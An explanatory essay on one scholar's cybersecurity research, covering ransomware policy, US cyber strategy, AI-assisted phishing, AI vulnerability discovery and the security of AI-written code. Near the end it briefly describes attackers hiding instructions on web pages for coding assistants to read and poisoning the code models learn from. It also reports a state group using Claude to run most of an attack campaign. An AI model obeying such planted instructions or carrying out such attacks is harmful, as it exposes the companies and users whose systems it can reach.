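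In July, Iranian state hackers encrypted and wiped Albanian government systems. In their ransom note, they denounced the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group that Albania hosts. This time the attacker was a state with an obvious political grievance, but because the hackers had wiped data as well as encrypting it, Albania had little reason to think giving in would recover everything. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran that September.

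Neither case fully confirms the prediction, and public cases are a biased sample because a government that gave in quietly would have good reason to keep the deal secret. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told The Washington Times he doubted that a hacker could win much by locking up data and publicly demanding a new policy, but thought a quiet demand might work. Five years on, the prediction seems to overstate how easily a criminal method would carry over to politics, though Jun's range runs to 2031.

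### Insurance, backups and reporting

Jun's policy advice mostly aimed to make ransoms smaller and easier to refuse. She wanted governments to subsidize backups and insurers to pay for recovery instead of ransoms. *The Pros and Cons of Mandating Reporting From Ransomware Victims* (Jun and Kostyuk, 2021) gives an example in which a gang demands $5 million and recovery without the key would cost $10 million. A victim whose insurance covers only the ransom will probably pay it, while one whose insurance covers only the recovery has a reason to refuse.

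But the insurer then pays twice as much, while most of the benefit goes to potential victims whom the gang may no longer find worth attacking. Few insurers would choose this without regulation or a subsidy.

Later economic models support part of the advice. Perdikakis (2026), in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand*, found that insurance makes refusal more bearable but also gives the victim more money to pay with. Hackers demand less if they can see the insurance contract, but if they can't and the victim is short of cash, insurance can push ransoms up. Caps on ransom coverage can help. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* gives a more pessimistic account of taxes and subsidies, because gangs can adjust their demands in ways that make victims more willing to pay. In that case, a ban on payments may be the only remedy.

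In the summer and fall of 2021, members of Congress introduced three bills to make victims report attacks, with deadlines from 24 to 72 hours. Jun and Kostyuk saw the appeal of such a requirement, since too few companies report attacks when they bear the embarrassment and everyone else benefits from the information. Payment details can also help investigators, as when the FBI recovered about $2.3 million of Colonial's ransom.

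But Jun and Kostyuk expected gangs to adapt. Many already steal data before encrypting it, and they could threaten to publish it if a victim that has paid goes to the police. They could also charge more to cover the added risk, like the gang REvil, which added 10 percent for payment in bitcoin instead of a more private currency. Large companies might prefer a fine to disclosure, or pay through an intermediary. Jun and Kostyuk therefore thought the government should offer victims something useful, such as help recovering the ransom. They noted that the FBI had damaged its case by withholding decryption keys for three weeks after the attack on the software company Kaseya in July 2021.

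In March 2022, Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 closes one of the gaps Jun and Kostyuk worried about. According to The Strategist's *Mandatory ransomware reporting*, victims have 72 hours to report payments made through third parties, and the act also covers non-monetary benefits.

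### The 2022 brief on US strategy

In *Preparing the next phase of US cyber strategy* (2022), Jun examined Defend Forward, a US military policy adopted in 2018 to try to disrupt hackers at their source, before they reach American networks. Supporters hoped that constant disruption would make rivals spend more on defense and eventually attack less. Jun worried that it might make some of them more reckless.

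Jun reasoned that hackers who expect to lose their access soon have less reason to test their malware or limit its spread. In early 2021, for example, a Chinese group learned that Microsoft was about to fix a flaw in its Exchange email software. The group rushed to plant back doors on hundreds of thousands of servers, which left those servers open to criminals as well. Jun thought hackers under pressure might also automate more of their work, so that an attack would continue even if the United States took down the servers controlling it.

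She also thought Defend Forward could undermine deterrence. The United States and China may each hold back from attacking the other's power grid because both grids are vulnerable. If the United States suddenly removed Chinese hackers from its grid during a crisis, it might consider this purely defensive, but China might think the United States was preparing to attack. Jun had explained in the Atlantic Council's *The 5×5* (2021) that such a balance is fragile because one side may care less about its grid, and either side may lose its access overnight. The cyber commitment problem also applies here, because a country can't prove that it could retaliate without showing the other side what to fix.

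Jun recommended that Washington stop presenting Defend Forward as deterrence and talk to its rivals directly about which systems are off limits. She also suggested an agreement against worms (malware that spreads by itself), or at least a rule that every worm must have a kill switch, with experts to check the code. The talks are more practical, because few states are likely to let outsiders inspect their malware and risk teaching their targets how to block it.

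## How AI changes hacking and software security

By early 2024, the chief technology officer of U.S. Army Cyber Command had said that AI was starting to shift the advantage from attackers to defenders, while the White House had warned of powerful new attacks in its executive order on AI. Jun (2024) argued in *How Will AI Change Cyber Operations?*, an essay for War on the Rocks, that officials were asking the wrong question.

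### Why Jun rejected the offense-defense question

The offense-defense balance is the question of whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more overall. Political scientists first used the idea to explain war, since states have more reason to attack when attacking is easier than defending. Jun thought the idea worked badly for AI and hacking because the same tool can help either side, depending on laws, budgets and business incentives. She expected AI to change which targets hackers can exploit, and to help some hackers much more than others.

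Her main example was fuzzing, which means feeding a program many random or altered inputs to find those that make it fail. A failure can reveal a flaw such as a buffer overflow, in which a program writes data past the end of the space set aside for it and overwrites adjacent memory. Fuzzing used to be hard on a large scale because people had to do key steps by hand and often tested only part of the code. Jun expected language models to generate suitable inputs in bulk, so a team could test all of its code.

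Whether AI tools that find software flaws help attackers or defenders depends on who uses them first. A developer who uses one to find a flaw before releasing a program can easily fix it before any attacker can exploit it. Once thousands of companies have installed the program, often as a component of other software, patching can take months or years, and an attacker who finds the flaw with the same tool can exploit it throughout that time.

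Governments also affect the outcome when they choose whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, which is the focus of Jun's planned study with Kostyuk. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and China has different rules. If AI helps rivals stockpile more secret flaws, the United States could enlarge its own stockpile or disclose more flaws so that companies can fix them. Jun raised this question but did not settle it.

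### Phishing

Jun's other main example was phishing, in which hackers send emails that trick people into clicking on a malicious link. She cited an IBM study in which a language model took five minutes to produce a phishing email, while trained people took 16 hours. Slightly fewer people clicked on the AI's email. Jun called this a "quality versus efficiency tradeoff".

At those speeds, the model could write 192 emails in the time people needed for one. A ransomware gang that will take any victim should be willing to accept a slightly lower click rate. A state hacking group trying to get into one particular ministry unnoticed gains much less, and may already employ people who write such emails well. Jun concluded that criminals would probably break into more networks, so defenders should work harder on stopping intruders who are already inside. She also wanted email systems to flag suspicious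 messages, so that less would depend on each worker's judgment.

The quality gap soon narrowed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people. An AI system that researched its targets and wrote to them without human help got 54 percent to click, the same rate as human experts. Ordinary spam got 12 percent. The sample was small, but the result suggests that attackers can now target phishing emails cheaply. Jun had expected personalized emails to raise click rates. But personalization also makes AI more useful to state hackers, who are selective about their targets, and this weakens her contrast between states and criminals.

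### The debate since 2024

Some readers of Jun's essay still asked the question she wanted to drop, whether AI favors offense or defense. An Army cyber officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute quoted her phrase "sharper swords, tougher shields" while arguing that most of AI's value at the time was in defense.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Jun's CSET colleague Andrew Lohn (2025) collected nine existing arguments that hacking favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, then considered how AI might change each one. One argument for attackers is that they need to succeed only once, while one for defenders is that they control the networks where the fighting takes place. Lohn also took 48 broader claims about cyber conflict from other scholars, and ended up with 44 ways AI might matter.

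Like Jun, Lohn found no single answer. One reason is that "balance" can refer to the cost of attack and defense, the damage attacks do, the influence a state gains by threatening them, or the annoyance of remembering 30 passwords. Lohn still thought it useful to ask which way AI would shift the balance. In its summary of the study, CSET said defenders could gain more than attackers if AI does defensive work reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws, but it called that advantage "far from guaranteed".

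The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more worried. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) accepted that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, but gave three reasons why this might change:

- The best AI systems are expensive to run. Defenders may not be able to afford them for their whole attack surface (all the points at which someone could attack), while an attacker can spend everything on one part of it.
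- AI may eventually carry out entire attacks without people, which would remove the months of planning that now limit what hackers can do in a war.
- AI makes mistakes, and attackers who don't mind collateral damage can tolerate them more easily than defenders can.

Lennart Maschmeyer, who also teaches at Georgia Tech, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026). He argues that attackers depend on deception, which AI does poorly, while defenders depend on detection, which it does well. In his view, defenders' advantage grows with the stakes, because large organizations have more data for AI to analyze and the hackers who target them need more cunning.

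In Maschmeyer's best-known case, a Chinese state group used Anthropic's Claude model in 2025 to attack about 30 targets. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, mostly with known tools, and only a few of the attacks succeeded. In a later case, activists used AI to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, but needed more than 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, hackers had stolen more than 15 times as much data without AI.

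The Chinese case is weaker evidence than it looks. We can't learn much about AI from a low success rate unless we know how often human hackers fail against similar targets, and the rate may not matter much if attempts take little effort or money. Jun makes the same argument about phishing. Her approach also helps with the disagreement between CNAS and Maschmeyer about who suffers more from AI's mistakes. A criminal who fails against 25 companies can move on to the next 25, while a spy who fails once may alert the only target that matters.

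The three have similar views on some points. Maschmeyer expects small organizations to suffer most, because AI helps unskilled attackers and advanced defenses are expensive. The forecast that defenders will have the advantage also depends on organizations patching flaws much faster than they do now.

### Finding and fixing flaws in 2026

AI has become much better at finding flaws since Jun wrote her essay. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, language models found under 20 percent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses Claude to search for flaws in widely used software, the day before Maschmeyer's article appeared in April. Much of this software is open source, meaning anyone can read and reuse the code.

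By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 and confirmed about 94 percent of those, so human review was the main bottleneck. Patching was also slow. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the project's May figures for comparison.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
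| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects notified | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the number of open reports roughly tripled. That increase probably overstates the problem somewhat. Anthropic explains that finders conventionally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, so developers still had time to fix some of these. Another 3,225 of the reports went to developers without an outside check, and some may be false alarms. But users remain exposed to patched flaws until they install the patches.

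The security company VulnCheck doubts that the flaws matter much. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of all those published in the year, and found that hackers had exploited only two. This finding is less reassuring about the thousands of flaws that are still secret, which other people with good AI models may be able to find.

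Greig (2026) reported in *Google* that the number of software flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Hackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Google attributed this increase mainly to hackers exploiting known flaws quickly, rather than to a large number of new ones.

A patch can help attackers, since comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Google has found an AI tool built to make this comparison and produce a working attack, according to Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of the problem, before the patch was public.

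In October 2026, some website operators took their sites offline after serious flaws came to light in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on, because they did not expect to install the patches before attackers struck. EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026) lists the Dutch government and the European Patent Office among those affected.

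Jun's argument about patching has therefore held up well, better than her assumptions about what AI can do. She treated AI mainly as a way to improve fuzzing, which is best at finding flaws that make a program crash. Claude has also found other kinds of flaws, including one that let outsiders get administrator access to the messaging program Rocket.Chat and another that let attackers forge security certificates. AI's discoveries are still uneven, as she predicted. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reported that the flaws AI finds are more likely than others to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

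Jun also thought AI-written attack code would make little difference, because hackers could already buy, rent or share what they needed, but that no longer looks right. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had used AI to build a working attack on a flaw the software's makers did not know about, the first confirmed case of its kind. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes the attack as a way around the two-factor login of a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it widely but made mistakes that probably hindered them. They were the kind of opportunistic attackers Jun expected to benefit most from AI.

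But state hackers seem to have gained more than she expected. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that Chinese, North Korean and Russian state groups use AI to look for software flaws. A new flaw is valuable even to a group with only one target, so the trade-off she saw in phishing does not apply.

### The CSET study of AI-written code

In a 2024 essay, Jun suggested that ordinary programmers might do more harm with AI than hackers would, by filling software with mistakes that hackers already know how to exploit. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), written at CSET, followed up on this idea and described three risks.

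The most direct risk is that AI writes insecure code. In a 2021 study, about 40 percent of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, had weaknesses from a standard list of the most dangerous ones. Models also invent the names of software packages. An attacker can create a malicious package under one of those names and wait for programmers to download it. Yet in a 2023 survey of 537 technology workers and managers, 76 percent said AI code was more secure than human code.

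Attackers can also target AI models. They can plant bad code in the public collections that models learn from, or hide instructions on a web page that a coding assistant will read. An assistant with broad access to a company's systems gives attackers another way into those systems.

The last risk is to future software. Insecure AI-written code that ends up in public collections may become training data for the next models, which could then reproduce its flaws. Companies that produce code faster also have more of it to maintain, possibly with fewer people who understand it.

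To test the first risk, Ji and colleagues gave five models the same 67 requests for programs in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. One request was for a function that copies as many bytes as the user specifies into a 256-byte buffer, with the assurance that this leaves "plenty of room". If the model's code doesn't check the number of bytes, it has a buffer overflow, because a user can make it write past the end of the buffer.

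A program called ESBMC then checked the code by searching mathematically for any case in which the code would do something unsafe, such as reading outside a list or dividing by zero. When code would not compile (turn into a program that can run), the researchers asked the model again. The table shows the number of snippets ESBMC still could not process.

| Model | Snippets | Could not process | Other results |
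| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67 | 9 | Most snippets that passed |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 6 | Second-most that passed |
| WizardCoder | 67 | 6 | Most snippets with bugs |
| Mistral | 67 | 12 | Often wrote fragments, not whole programs |
| Code Llama | 62 | 13 | Only 19% passed, the lowest share |

Across all five models, about 48 percent of the snippets had at least one bug that ESBMC could detect, and about 30 percent passed. The rest did not compile or caused other errors. Every model wrote buggy code for at least 40 percent of the requests. The most common bugs were memory errors, some of which could let an attacker crash or take control of a program.

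These scores are outdated because they describe models as of early 2024. Three of the five had only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which was small even then. The results also cover just one programming language, which is especially prone to memory errors. Most importantly, the requests came from a set designed to elicit bugs. The study didn't compare the models with human programmers, so it can't show whether programmers would have done better.

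Ji and colleagues suggested treating 48 percent as a rough upper bound on the share of insecure code a model produces with little supervision. That bound seems too low, because the test could not catch every kind of flaw. For example, code that is missing a password check can still pass a test for memory errors.

### Newer models

Newer models still often wrote insecure code. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had models write the server side of web applications and then attacked the results. On average, the researchers could break into about half of the programs that otherwise worked correctly. This is a more direct test than ESBMC because it shows that an attack works.

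In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested AI agents on 200 tasks from real open-source projects. One agent, using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 61 percent of the tasks, but only 10.5 percent of its solutions were both working and secure. The researchers chose tasks on which human programmers had already introduced flaws, so the test was harder than typical programming work.

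The CSET finding therefore still held in 2025, in other languages and with much better models. The models of late 2026 are even better at finding flaws, which should help them check their own code if programmers or coding tools tell them to. But a model that can find a flaw when asked may still write one when told only to make a program work.

### Who should check the code

Ji and colleagues argued that individual users should not be solely responsible for making AI-generated code secure. Large companies can usually review the code with their existing procedures, but small businesses may lack the staff or never think to check. The researchers wanted AI developers to remove known insecure code from training data and test their models for security. Most popular model rankings at the time measured only whether code worked, which gave developers little reason to make it secure. Companies that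 sell coding tools could build in automatic checks, and government agencies could extend their guidance on secure software to AI models.

Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, launched in October 2026, follows some of this advice because an AI developer pays for the search. But the projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, still have to judge the results. Of the 34 published reports sent to curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, the developers had rejected 19 as not being security flaws by early November, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine, according to VulnCheck.
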